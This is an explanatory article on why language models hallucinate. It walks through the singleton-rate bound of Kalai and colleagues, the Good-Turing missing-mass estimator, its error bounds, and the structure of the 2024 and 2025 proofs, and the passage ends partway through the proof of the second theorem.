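# Rarely Seen Facts and Hallucination: Why Facts Appearing Once in Training Data Predict Wrong Answers

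## The claim and the terms it uses

Language models are programs that produce text, some of it false. One of the many explanations researchers have offered is statistical. It gives a minimum share of wrong answers that someone could, in principle, estimate from the training text before asking the model anything. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, we should expect a base model (one that has been through only the first stage of training) to give false answers on at least 20% of birthday facts.

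The mathematics behind the claim is about birthdays that never appeared in the training text, and it uses the birthdays that appeared only once to estimate how much is missing. A reader will naturally take the claim's wording to mean instead that the model goes wrong on the birthdays that appeared once.

A fact that appears exactly once in the training data is a singleton, and the singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, rather than by the number of different facts. In a training set with 1,000 statements of birthdays, for example, 200 might be about people who appear once and 800 about 20 celebrities who appear 40 times each. The singleton rate is then 200 out of 1,000, or 20%, even though 200 of the 220 people (91%) are singletons. The predicted errors are likewise a share of the questions that would come from the same source in the same proportions,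 including the frequent questions about celebrities, rather than a share of the people. The result goes back to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), which uses the term "monofacts" where the 2025 paper uses "singletons". Some later work, such as *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), still uses "monofact rate".

### Base models and post-training

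Developers build a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they run a very large amount of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers so that it predicts the text better. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "had a tuna", both "sandwich" and "salad" should get a fairly high probability. The training score is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token. Lower scores are better, so a model that gave the actual token a probability of 1 in 2 does better than one that gave it 1 in 100. Pretraining produces the base model.

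The same model can write text by picking a token according to its probabilities, adding it to the end, and repeating. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole passage, so a text predictor and a text generator are mathematically the same object. But people want different things from them. Kalai and Vempala use an invented sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard is useful if it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", but if a program writes such sentences unprompted, they will nearly always be false.

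The training score does not depend on whether the text is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account of the research, explains that pretraining text has no true-or-false labels. The model gets examples of fluent language and has to approximate the distribution of such language. If it does this well, it will be roughly calibrated, meaning the probabilities it assigns match how often statements of that kind occur in the source of its training data. The prediction about birthdays depends on this calibration, which is why it is a prediction about base models.

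Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers and developers train the model to give the kind that people preferred. All chatbots in public use have had some post-training, so the 20% figure does not carry over to them directly. In a December 2025 talk with the same title as the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce the rate of such errors to zero. He and his co-authors think it falls short in practice because most tests of language models give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer, while a blind guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being marked correct.

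### Hallucination and abstention

A hallucination is a plausible false statement produced by a language model. "Plausible" matters here. Trigram models, an old type that chose each word by looking only at the previous two, hardly had a hallucination problem, because most of what they produced was gibberish. A wrong birthday is about as clean a case as one could ask for: the answer is a perfectly good date, and it looks no different from the right one. (Kalai and colleagues open their paper with an example, three wrong dates that a chatbot gave for Kalai's own birthday.)

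Some researchers use "hallucination" differently, for any output without support in the training data. Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors, so no false statement can have support in it, and the difference between the definitions disappears in their theory. Real training text does contain errors, and models repeat them, but that is a separate source of false answers from the one discussed here.

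The definition also covers another kind of error. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The correct answer, 1, can be found by counting the letters in the question, so missing data doesn't explain the mistake and the singleton rate has no bearing on it.

Abstention means saying "I don't know" (IDK) instead of giving an answer. An abstention is neither right nor wrong, so a model's error rate can't be worked out from its accuracy alone. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its older model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%. But o4-mini was wrong on 75% of the questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini on 26%, because the newer model abstained on about half of them and o4-mini on almost none.

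The claim applies to models that have learned to predict text well, not to all possible models. A program that always abstained by replying IDK would never hallucinate, but it would predict text very poorly, because people who write about birthdays mostly state them. A model that predicts text well will give dates about as often as its sources do.

### Arbitrary facts and systematic facts

An arbitrary fact is one that can't be worked out from a rule or pattern. A birthday is the standard example, because it can't be inferred from the person's name, job and home town, or from other people's birthdays. A systematic fact follows from a rule. Examples are 3 + 8 = 11 and Kalai and Vempala's 572 < 120523. Nobody may well have written that inequality down before they did, but a model that has learned to compare numbers will still get it right.

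So a model loses little if a particular sum is missing from its training text, but if a birthday is missing, no method of learning from that text can supply it. The claim is therefore restricted to arbitrary facts. Models do fail on systematic questions, such as the count of Ds above, but a better model can answer these correctly without any new facts. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted correctly.

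The 2025 paper defines an arbitrary fact more strictly than ordinary usage does. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from equally likely possibilities and independently of every other question, so learning a thousand birthdays doesn't help a model guess another. Real birthdays nearly fit this definition, but twins share theirs and births aren't spread perfectly evenly over the year. Lunches fit less well. Kalai and Vempala treat who ate what, and where, as arbitrary, but they exclude people who eat the same thing in the same place every day, because a model could learn the habit and infer a lunch it had never read about.

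An arbitrary fact can still be common in training data. Einstein's birthday is as arbitrary as anyone's, but it appears in so many documents that large models seldom get it wrong. The titles of research articles are also arbitrary, since no rule produces them, and language models became notorious for inventing them. Yet a published article normally appears in several places, such as its author's CV, an institution's web pages and competing indexes that try to list everything. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason why models must invent article titles, and that the cause is probably something else, such as the limited capacity of a model that has to store a great many other things too. The singleton argument gives a strong reason to expect errors only where facts are arbitrary and a good share of them are rare.

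### Unseen facts and once-seen facts

Suppose a woman's date of birth appears in only one document in the training text, an obituary, and her brother's appears in none. Someone then asks a base model for both dates.

The brother's birthday is an unseen fact. The model had no opportunity to learn it, and if it names a date at random, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. The sister's birthday is a once-seen fact. It was in the training data, so a wrong answer about it needs a different explanation. Perhaps one exposure (one presentation of the fact during training) changed the model too little for it to store the date, or later training erased what it had stored. Or perhaps the model stored the date but fails to produce it when the question is worded differently from the obituary.

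Rarity can lead to errors in both cases, but singletons play a different part in each. For unseen facts, they help estimate how much is missing. If a large share of the birthdays in a collection occur only once, the source probably has many more, and the next document from it may well give a birthday that the collection lacks. I. J. Good published an estimator based on this idea in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. Here, the sister's obituary suggests that there are people like her brother, whether or not the model gets her own birthday right. In the other case, the model fails to retain what it saw once, so it gets questions about the singletons themselves wrong.

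The theorems concern unseen facts. A model that could reproduce every birthday it had seen even once would face the same lower bound on its errors, because it would still have no information about birthdays missing from its training data. Vempala's talk is clearer on this than the written version. In the talk, he set the lower bound for arbitrary facts at the share of valid data that was absent from training, and did not mention singletons. *Innovation* (2026), a later theory paper, also separates observed statements from unobserved ones, and defines the missing mass as the total probability of the unobserved statements.

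Many retellings describe the other mechanism or don't make clear which one they mean. *Why Do Language Models Hallucinate?*, a blog post on the 2025 paper, explains the errors by saying that some facts are rare or unique, and gives the example of a birthday mentioned only once. heise online's *OpenAI Paper*, a news report, attributes hallucinations to facts that seldom occur. OpenAI's own account lends this reading some support, since it blames "arbitrary low-frequency facts", a phrase that fits the other mechanism at least as well as the first. United Nations University's *Why AI Keeps Making Up Facts* repeats the 20% example and calls the singleton rate a "powerful predictive tool", but applies the figure to "the AI" in general rather than only to base models.

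These writers may be right that models do badly on facts that appear only once in their training data. This is a reasonable hypothesis about how models retain training data, but the theorems don't establish it. The two mechanisms also call for different remedies. Including the obituary ten times in the training data might well fix the model's answer about the sister, but it would do nothing for the answer about her brother. Repetition would also make the singleton rate a misleading measure of missing facts, because copying every document in a training set once would reduce the rate to zero without adding any of the missing birthdays.

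In a real model the two kinds of error can occur together, and they look alike in the model's answers. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, draw a related distinction between facts a model hasn't stored (the empty shelves) and facts it has stored but can't retrieve (the lost keys). Their distinction differs from the one here because an empty shelf may mean either that the fact never appeared in the training text or that it appeared but the model didn't retain it. Testing the finished model can't by itself show which.

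### The kinds of evidence

Three kinds of evidence bear on this. Statistical theory can show what must happen to any model, however large or well designed, if certain assumptions hold, but those assumptions may not hold for a real model and real text. In controlled training, researchers write the facts themselves and decide how often each one appears, as Miao and Kearns did in the simulations that *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* cites. Because they know which facts were unseen and which were seen once, they can separate the two mechanisms and draw conclusions about causes. These experiments are less realistic, though, because the models tend to be small and the facts artificial. Observational studies examine which facts existing models get wrong; Calderon and colleagues, for example, asked 13 models about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. This is the only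 evidence about the systems people use, but it is the hardest to interpret. Facts that are rare in text tend to be unusual in other ways, post-training has changed how the models respond, and for most commercial models nobody outside the company can check how often, if at all, a given birthday appeared in the training data.

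## How facts seen once measure what was never seen

Turing and Good developed the estimator at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre of the Second World War, while working on the German Enigma cipher. A codebreaker who has collected some of the keys in use wants to know how likely the next message is to use a key not yet collected. When Good published the method in 1953, he wrote about animal species instead of keys, because a naturalist who has caught some of the species in a forest has the same problem. Ecologists and linguists have used it ever since.

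The codebreaker and the naturalist both want to know the missing mass, the probability that the next example from the same source concerns something absent from the collection. This probability depends entirely on things nobody has recorded, so it's odd that anyone can measure it. Turing estimated it with the number that, for training examples, we have been calling the singleton rate.

### Leaving one example out

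We remove one statement at random from a collection of N statements of birthdays. If the person it concerns doesn't appear in the other N − 1, that person is a singleton, meaning that the collection contained only one statement about them. The chance of this happening is therefore the number of singletons divided by N.

The next step assumes that all N statements are independent draws from one source. The removed statement is then no different from a fresh one drawn last, so the singleton rate is a fair estimate of the chance that a fresh statement is new to a collection of N − 1. When N is large, this is almost the same as the chance for a collection of N, which is what we wanted.

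The algebra shows how little it matters. Let p be the probability that a random statement from the source concerns a particular person. The chance that N independent statements all miss this person is (1 − p)^N, and the chance that the next one concerns them is p. Adding up over everybody in the source:

expected missing mass = Σ p(1 − p)^N

For the same person to be a singleton, one statement has to concern them and the other N − 1 have to miss them. There are N positions for that one statement, so the probability is N·p(1 − p)^(N−1). Adding up over everybody gives the expected number of singletons, and dividing by N gives:

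expected singleton rate = Σ p(1 − p)^(N−1)

The two sums differ only by one factor of (1 − p) in each term. In *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2017) state that the expected missing mass after N draws exactly equals the expected singleton rate after N + 1, a result they credit to Good and Turing.

Subtracting the expected missing mass from the expected singleton rate leaves Σ p²(1 − p)^(N−1). This can't be negative, so on average the singleton rate is slightly too high, if anything. The difference also equals 1/N times the expected total probability of the people who appear exactly once. That total can't exceed 1, so the difference lies between 0 and 1/N. For example, if a source has 1,000 equally likely people and we draw 1,000 statements, the expected missing mass is 36.77% and the expected singleton rate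 is 36.81%.

The derivation holds however the frequencies are spread. The gap is at most 1/N whether the source has a few celebrities and millions of obscure people or everybody is equally obscure.

### How close the estimate is in one collection

So far this is about averages, and anyone who applies the method has just one collection. In 2000 McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, gave a confidence interval for the actual missing mass. McAllester and Ortiz (2003), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass and for Histogram Rule Error*, then proved limits on how far the missing mass strays from its own average, again for any spread of frequencies. Kalai and colleagues combine these results into the bound that their theorem uses. With probability at least 1 − γ,

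|missing mass − singleton rate| ≤ 1/N + 2.42·√(ln(4/γ)/N)

The 1/N is the gap between the two averages. The other term allows for chance variation in the sample, which can push both quantities away from their averages. This variation is easy to bound for the singleton rate, because replacing one example changes the number of singletons by at most two, and so changes the rate by at most 2/N.

With 1,000 statements and γ = 1%, the bound is about 19 percentage points. A measured singleton rate of 20% is compatible with a missing mass from 1% to 39%, a range too wide to be very useful. The bound falls to 0.6 points with a million statements and 0.06 points with 100 million.

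The bound holds with 99% confidence, but the usual error is much smaller. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the method's average squared error is between 0.6080/N and 0.6179/N for the least favorable source. For 1,000 statements, the typical error is therefore about 2.5 percentage points at worst. The same paper proves that no method can get the worst case below 0.25/N, or about 1.6 points here, so a better formula could cut the worst-case error by at most about a third.

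These errors are in percentage points, so they matter more when the singleton rate is low. With a million statements and a singleton rate of 0.3%, the 99% bound doesn't exclude a missing mass of zero. Ben-Hamou and colleagues show that if rare items make up a large part of the source, the ratio of the estimate to the true missing mass tends to 1 as the collection grows. The ratio doesn't tend to 1 for every source. If each item is half as likely as the one before it, a collection of any size has only one or two singletons on average. Often it has none, and then the estimate is zero even though some items are always missing.

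### Share of mentions and share of people

Suppose a collection mentions birthdays 1,000 times, with 200 people appearing once each and 40 appearing 20 times each. The singleton rate is 200 out of 1,000 mentions, or 20%, though 83% of the 240 people are singletons.

The estimate of the missing mass is 20%, because a mention removed at random has a 200 in 1,000 chance of being the only one about its person. The 83% is the chance that a person picked at random from a list of names was mentioned only once. That treats every person as equally likely to come up, but the source mentions some people far more often than others. The same 40 people account for 800 of the 1,000 mentions so far, and there's no reason to expect their share to fall now. If the missing mass were 83%, about five of the next six mentions would be about somebody new.

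It helps to keep the 200 singletons and divide the other 800 mentions differently:

| People who appear more than once | Different people in all | Singletons as a share of people | Singleton rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 people, 200 mentions each | 204 | 98% | 20% |
| 40 people, 20 mentions each | 240 | 83% | 20% |
| 400 people, 2 mentions each | 600 | 33% | 20% |

The share of people who appear once ranges from 33% to 98% depending on how the repeated mentions are divided up, but the estimate of the missing mass doesn't change. Using 83% instead of the singleton rate in the theorem about wrong answers would give a minimum error rate about four times too high. This is an easy mistake to make, because Kalai and colleagues describe the singleton rate in words as "the fraction of training facts that appear once". Most people would take that to mean a share of the different facts, but the formal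 definition divides by N.

The 20% isn't an estimate of how many people are missing. The missing fifth could be a few hundred people who each come up about once in a thousand mentions, or two million people who each come up once in ten million.

The share of future mentions that will be about singletons generally differs from the share that will be about unseen facts. The leave-one-out argument gives an estimate for it too. A removed mention is about somebody who appears exactly once in the rest only if that person had two mentions to begin with. So the probability that the next mention is about a once-seen person is roughly twice the number of people who appear exactly twice, divided by N.

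### What happens with more data

As a collection grows, some people who appeared once get a second mention and are no longer singletons. But the collection also gains new people, most of them obscure, who start out as singletons. Whether singletons become scarce depends on how many rarely mentioned people the source has.

The standard way to describe this is a power law, in which the frequency of the j-th most mentioned person is proportional to j^(−1/a), at least for large j. The tail index a is between 0 and 1, and a higher value means a longer tail of rarely mentioned people. With a = 0.5, the frequency is inversely proportional to the square of the rank, so the person at rank 10,000 gets a hundredth of the mentions of the person at rank 1,000.

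Samuel Karlin worked out the consequences in 1967, and *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* (Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman, 2007) collected and extended his results. As N grows, the number of different people in the collection grows roughly as N^a, and the share of them who are singletons approaches a. The number of singletons therefore also grows roughly as N^a, so the singleton rate, which is that number divided by N, falls roughly as N^(a−1). The missing mass also falls roughly as N^(a−1).

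Take a = 0.5, which makes the arithmetic easy, and suppose that a collection of a million mentions covers 400,000 people. With 100 times more data, the number of people grows by a factor of 100^0.5, which is 10:

| | 1 million mentions | 100 million mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Different people | 400,000 | 4 million |
| Singletons | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Singletons as a share of people | 50% | 50% |
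| Singleton rate | 20% | 2% |

So there are ten times as many singletons as before, and they are still half of all the people, but the missing mass is a tenth of what it was.

The same theory predicts how many people appear exactly twice, which for a = 0.5 is one in eight. In the smaller collection that is 50,000 people. Doubling this and dividing by the million mentions gives a 10% probability that the next mention is about a once-seen person, against 20% for an unseen one. Once-seen people made up 20% of the mentions in the collection but will make up only about 10% of the next ones. Many of them are so rare that they appeared only by luck, and a new draw is more likely to turn up someone else equally rare than one of them.

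The singleton rate falls much more slowly when a is close to 1. With a = 0.9, the same hundredfold increase in data would lower a singleton rate of 20% only to about 13%. At a = 1, nearly all the different people in a large collection are singletons, and the missing mass falls more slowly than any power of N.

Ben-Hamou and colleagues point out that, under a power law, the share of people who are singletons is an estimate of a. We can therefore use this share to estimate how slowly the missing mass will shrink with more data, and the singleton rate to estimate how large it is now. We can also combine the two to predict the number of new people in a larger collection. For the million mentions above, their formula gives about 166,000 new people in a second million, compared with the 200,000 we would get if the missing mass stayed at 20% throughout.

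Kalai and Vempala ask what facts, if any, could still appear only once in a training set that covers the whole web. Part of their answer is that under power-law distributions "a constant fraction of entities appear exactly once", however large the dataset. This agrees with Karlin's result for entities, meaning distinct people or things, and it answers the worry that a large enough dataset would run out of singletons. But their theorem uses the singleton rate, which falls as the data grow, so the remark gives no reason to think that the missing mass, or the minimum error rate derived from it, stays the same from one generation of training sets to the next.

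A power law can't hold forever, because the number of people with birthdays is finite. Gnedin and colleagues treat an infinite list as an approximation to a large finite population. A collection in which nearly everybody appears several times has few singletons by either measure. If the tail is thin enough, as when each item is half as likely as the one before, the share of distinct items that are singletons goes to zero as the collection grows, even though the list is infinite.

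### What counts as one occurrence

Facts are harder to count in web text than in a hand-made list of birthdays, because different pages can word the same fact differently. One page might give a woman's date of birth as 3 May 1960, and another might report that she turned 60 on 3 May 2020. A count of exact wordings would record two singletons, even though this is one fact that appears twice. Counting this way would greatly inflate the singleton rate, because most sentences longer than a few words are unique.

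Applying the theory requires counting facts. Kalai and Vempala assume a rule that maps each document to the fact it states, and many documents can state the same fact. Kalai and colleagues assume that each fact can be written in only one way, and they count questions. They define a singleton as a question that appears exactly once with an answer other than "I don't know". A page that says someone's birthday is unknown therefore adds to N but can't produce a singleton. Neither paper gives a method for counting in real text, which would require matching paraphrases and translations while distinguishing between two people named John Smith.

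The denominator needs the same care. Suppose a training set has a million documents, of which 10,000 state a birthday, and 2,000 of those are the only ones to give that person's birthday. These singletons are 20% of the birthday statements and 0.2% of all documents. The 20% estimates the chance that the next birthday statement is about someone whose birthday is not in the training set, and the 0.2% estimates the chance that the next document of any kind gives such a birthday. A claim about the share of birthday questions should therefore use birthday statements as the denominator.

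Copied pages are harder to deal with, because they break the assumption of independent draws. If 30 newspaper sites carry the same obituary, the woman in it appears 30 times and looks fairly well known, although somebody wrote about her only once. Even one extra copy of some pages can spoil the estimate. In the example of 1,000 mentions with 200 singletons, if each mention were in its own document and a web crawler (a program that collects pages) picked up a second copy of a random half of the documents, about 100 of the singletons would appear twice. The singleton rate would fall from 20% to about 7% (100 out of 1,500), although the same people would be missing as before.

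Developers remove many such copies before training, which is called deduplication. Kalai and Vempala mention it as another reason to expect singletons even in a very large training set. Removing the 29 extra obituaries brings the count closer to what the estimator requires. But if two writers independently produced the same short sentence about Einstein's birthday, those were two draws from the source, and a program that compares text will remove one of them.

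Too much deduplication can make the singleton rate misleading. If someone kept only one mention of each of the 240 people, every person would be a singleton and the rate would be 100%. In a sense this is correct, because the next mention to pass the filter would have to be about somebody new. But the rate is useless as an estimate for the original source, where most mentions are about people who have already come up many times. The singleton rate describes the process that produced the collection, including any filters, and that process may differ from the one that produces people's questions.

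Developers sometimes run a training set through a model more than once, and these repeated passes have the opposite effect. After a second pass over the 1,000 mentions, the model has had 2,000 exposures. The 200 singletons have appeared twice each, and the 40 other facts have appeared 40 times each. If we count exposures as examples, the singleton rate falls to zero but the missing mass doesn't change, just as when someone copies every document.

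The leave-one-out argument fails here because each mention now has a copy. When one mention is removed, its copy remains, so the removed mention is never new to the rest. A fresh mention from the source, however, may be new. The error bound fails for the same reason. For 2,000 independent draws, it would put the missing mass within about 13 percentage points of the singleton rate with 99% confidence, but here the singleton rate is zero and the missing mass may well still be 20%.

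Repeating examples could still change how often a model makes things up, by affecting how well it retains them or how well calibrated it is, and experiments can test this. But to reduce the missing mass, the second thousand mentions would have to be new draws from the source. At first, roughly one in five of those draws would be about somebody not already in the collection.

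## The proof of a floor on wrong answers

If the missing mass is 20%, one in five future birthday statements will be about somebody absent from the training data. A model could still avoid errors by abstaining on those people or by making statements only about people in its training data. The 2024 and 2025 proofs assume calibration to rule this out. A model that makes statements about unfamiliar people as often as its source does has to invent about a fifth of its output, and nearly all of that will be false.

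### The 2024 theorem

Kalai and Vempala assume an ideal source of documents. The n training documents are independent draws from it, none contains an error, and each states at most one fact. The model produces documents without prompts (texts that a user gives the model to respond to). These conditions are deliberately easy, so that flaws in the training data can't explain the floor.

The theorem covers every plausible statement of some kind, such as every combination of a person, a dish, a restaurant and a day. The true statements are facts and the false ones are possible hallucinations. The theorem has two main assumptions. The first, sparsity, is that false statements far outnumber true ones. The second, regularity, is that to someone who has read all the training data, every statement missing from it is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency in the source. The habitual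 lunches that Kalai and Vempala exclude would violate regularity.

Under these assumptions, for any method of training, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × |facts| / |possible hallucinations| − 7/√n

The vertical bars mean "the number of". To define miscalibration, Kalai and Vempala group statements that the model produces with similar probabilities. If a calibrated model produces each statement in a group about once in a billion documents, the average frequency of those statements in the source is also about one in a billion. Miscalibration is the share of the model's total probability that would have to move to make this true of every group. It depends on the statements' meaning, not their wording.

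Suppose the missing mass is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated. The statements absent from training include the missing facts and all the falsehoods, and nothing in the data separates the two. A calibrated model could give these absent statements much less than 20% of its output only by grouping the missing facts with facts from training, which would require distinguishing them from the falsehoods. It can't do that, so the absent statements get about 20% of the output. For the same reason, hardly any of this output can go to true statements, and the rest is hallucination.

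The factor of 300 comes from converting a bound on the average into one that holds with 99% probability. On average, the hallucination rate falls short of the missing mass (after subtracting miscalibration) by at most twice the ratio of facts to falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala multiply this bound by 150 using Markov's inequality, which implies that a quantity that is never negative reaches 150 times its average with probability at most 1 in 150. That accounts for two thirds of the 1% failure probability. The remaining third covers the random error in estimating the missing mass from singletons, which gives the 7/√n term.

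This term is large for birthdays. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the term is 300/364, or 0.82. Subtracting that from a singleton rate of 20% gives a negative number, so the 2024 theorem sets no floor on wrong answers in the birthday example at 99% confidence. The theorem is more useful for facts that can be wrong in more ways. If a lunch could be any of 1,000 dishes at any of 1,000 places, there are about a million false statements for each true one, and the term is only 0.0003.

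Real facts are rarely perfectly regular. For example, once the data give a person's birthday, the other 364 dates for that person can't be true, so they are less likely than the dates for someone who isn't in the data. Kalai and Vempala account for this by multiplying the 300 term by r, the ratio of the most likely unseen statement's probability to the average unseen statement's probability. If the training data covered half of all people, r would be about 2.

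Dropping the assumption about frequencies and keeping only the one about which statements are true weakens the bound much more, because it multiplies the term by the number of documents. With a million documents and a singleton rate of 20%, falsehoods would have to outnumber facts by more than 1.5 billion to one before the bound guaranteed any hallucination. *Innovation* points out that this version of the bound guarantees nothing once the training set is large enough. It also notes that a calibrated model must hallucinate at least sometimes if the missing mass is larger than the error term, but that hallucinating at a rate close to the missing mass is a stronger claim.

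### Turning a model into a classifier

In 2025 Kalai and colleagues published a more general proof that covers prompts and lets the model abstain. The model gets a question, such as when somebody's birthday is, and answers with a date or "I don't know" (IDK). IDK counts as a valid response. They assume that each question is as likely to come up in use as in training.

The proof compares producing valid responses with recognizing them. Kalai and colleagues call the recognition task the Is-It-Valid problem. Someone picks a question according to how often it comes up and tosses a coin. On heads, they attach a response from the source, whose responses are always valid. On tails, they attach a wrong response, with every wrong response equally likely. A program called a classifier then gets the pair and labels it as valid or as an error. Its misclassification rate is how often it is wrong, and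 random labeling would give 50%.

Any language model can classify responses as valid or as errors without extra training. For birthdays, we label a response valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/364, and an error otherwise. In general, the threshold is 1 divided by the number of wrong responses to the question that has the fewest. A model with no information about a person might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold, so a date is labeled valid only if the model gives it more than an even share of the probability.

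Theorem 1 of the 2025 paper connects the two tasks:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |valid| / |wrong| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's own responses that are wrong. |valid| is the largest number of valid responses to any question, and |wrong| is the smallest number of wrong ones. A birthday question has two valid responses, the right date and IDK, and 364 wrong dates, so |valid|/|wrong| is 2/364, or about half a percentage point.

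The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. Let A be the set of all responses, to all questions, that the model rates above the threshold. Then:

δ = |share of the model's responses that are in A − share of the source's responses that are in A|

For example, if 90% of the model's responses are in A but only 80% of the source's are, δ is 0.1.

The proof handles the responses above and below the threshold separately. I'll keep to birthdays, where the threshold is 1/364.

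Above the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are wrong dates that it labels valid. For a given question, each wrong date appears in the Is-It-Valid test with probability 1/2 × 1/364, because the coin has to land tails and the random choice has to fall on that date. But the model produces each date above the threshold with probability greater than 1/364. So each such wrong date adds more than twice as much to the model's error rate as to the misclassification rate.

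Below the threshold, the mistakes are valid responses that the classifier labels as errors. Because of the coin, valid responses appear in the test half as often as in the source, so the share of the source's responses that fall below the threshold is twice this part of the misclassification rate. The model's share is within δ of the source's. At most 2/364 of the model's responses can be both valid and below the threshold, because each question has only two valid responses and each has a probability of at most 1/364 there. The model's other below-threshold responses are wrong, and their share of all its responses is at least twice this part of the misclassification rate, minus 2/364, minus δ. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

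We can check this on a model that always picks one of the 365 dates at random. Suppose the source always gives a date. No date's probability is above the threshold, so A is empty and δ is 0. The classifier labels everything an error, which misclassifies only the valid dates, so the misclassification rate is 50%. The theorem then gives a floor of 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%, just above the floor.

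In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) run similar checks on models that make no errors. A model that always abstains gets nearly every valid date wrong as a classifier, but δ cancels the floor this would otherwise set. δ is close to 1 because all of the model's responses are in A, whereas few of the source's are. A model that matches the source exactly has a δ of 0, but its classifier makes so few mistakes that the small fraction offsets them.

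A model that only repeats its training statements also makes no errors. If there are no prompts and there are more possible wrong statements than training examples, A consists of exactly the statements the model has seen. If the missing mass is 20%, all of the model's output is in A, but only 80% of the source's output is. So δ is 20 points, just enough to cancel the floor of 20%. Whether the floor is meaningful for real models therefore depends heavily on whether training makes δ small.

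Theorem 1 applies beyond birthdays and other facts. Anything that makes valid responses hard to recognize leads to errors when a calibrated model generates text. Kalai and colleagues also apply the theorem to encrypted messages, which have a right answer that no efficient program should be able to find without the key. A good model can separate correct from incorrect spellings, so for spelling the misclassification rate is close to zero and the theorem gives no floor on errors.

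### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The training score, an average negative logarithm, is also called cross-entropy loss. Kalai and colleagues argue that if δ isn't zero, there is an easy way to lower this loss.

We multiply the probability of every response in A by the same number s, then rescale so that the probabilities for each question again add up to 1. Write m for the share of the model's responses in A and t for the share of the source's. With no prompts, or with the same m and t for every question, the loss changes by:

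ln(1 + (s − 1)m) − t·ln(s)

At s = 1 nothing has changed, and the slope of this expression is m − t, whose absolute value is δ. If the slope isn't zero, moving s a little in one direction lowers the loss. So a model that can make this adjustment must have δ = 0 at a minimum of the loss. With prompts the formula is longer, but the slope at s = 1 is still m − t.

In the example with m = 90% and t = 80%, the best choice is s = 0.44, which reduces the probability on the responses in A to 80% and lowers the loss by 0.044. Training works by reducing the loss, and this adjustment is very simple because it only slightly lowers the probability of the responses the model favors. It seems reasonable to expect a large network to learn it.

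This argument uses the loss averaged over the source, but developers train on a finite sample. Minimizing the loss on that sample would produce a model that only repeats what it has seen, with a δ equal to the missing mass. This is less of a worry in a single pass through the data, because each example is still new to the model when its loss is computed. After many passes, the loss on the training examples can be much lower than the loss on fresh text, which weakens the argument for a small δ.

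δ can in principle be measured, so we don't have to rely on the argument alone. Kalai and colleagues suggest comparing how often the model assigns a probability above the threshold to its own responses and to the source's. The source's responses should be ones that weren't in the training data, because a model that has memorized its training examples will assign high probability to nearly all of them.

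They offer less direct evidence, OpenAI's chart of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. The base model's probabilities matched how often it was right, and the match was worse after post-training. Kalai and Vempala, who reprint the chart, note that calibration on a multiple-choice test isn't the generative kind their theorem uses. They also cite a proof by Błasiok and colleagues that minimizing this sort of loss leads to calibrated networks, but add that it concerns a different architecture and a different notion of calibration. So there are good reasons to expect a small δ in base models, but neither the chart nor the proof measures it.

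The 2025 theorem also requires less calibration than the 2024 one. A weather forecaster's average forecast can be right over all the days when they put the chance of rain above 50%, even if they are too confident on some of those days and not confident enough on others. The 2025 theorem requires only this looser agreement, at a single threshold, whereas the 2024 theorem requires agreement within each group.

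### From unseen birthdays to wrong answers

Theorem 1 gives a floor only if we know the misclassification rate. Theorem 2 supplies that rate for arbitrary facts. The Arbitrary Facts model uses the paper's strict definition, in which each correct answer is an independent random draw. The source responds to each question with either the correct answer or IDK. The rate of IDK can vary by question, and some questions can come up far more often than others. The training data are N independent examples, each a question with its response.

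Kalai and colleagues begin the proof by adapting the estimator from the previous section to count only examples that give an answer. A question is unseen if the training data never answer it, even if some pages say the answer is unknown. The missing mass is the probability that the next example answers an unseen question. They treat every abstention (IDK) as the same item, whatever the question. This changes the count of singletons by at most one, so the singleton rate is still a good estimate of the missing mass.

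Kalai and colleagues call the next step the key trick. The birthday of the man in the earlier example appears nowhere in the training text. It didn't influence the training data, so it didn't influence the model either. The mathematics is therefore the same as if his birthday had been drawn at random from the 365 dates after training.

Suppose the trained model rates k of the 365 dates above the threshold for this man. When we draw his birthday, it lands outside those k dates with probability 1 − k/365, and then the classifier wrongly rejects the correct date. A random wrong date lands among the k dates with probability k/365, and then the classifier wrongly accepts it. The Is-It-Valid test uses valid and wrong responses half the time each, so if the source always states his birthday, the expected misclassification rate is:

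1/2 × (1 − k/365) + 1/2 × (k/365) = 1/2

The k cancels out, so a model does no better than a coin toss, regardless of its size, its training method or how many dates, if any, it favors.

If the source sometimes responds with IDK, the classifier may do well on those responses, so the proof includes only actual answers. The expected misclassification rate over all unseen questions is then at least half the missing mass.

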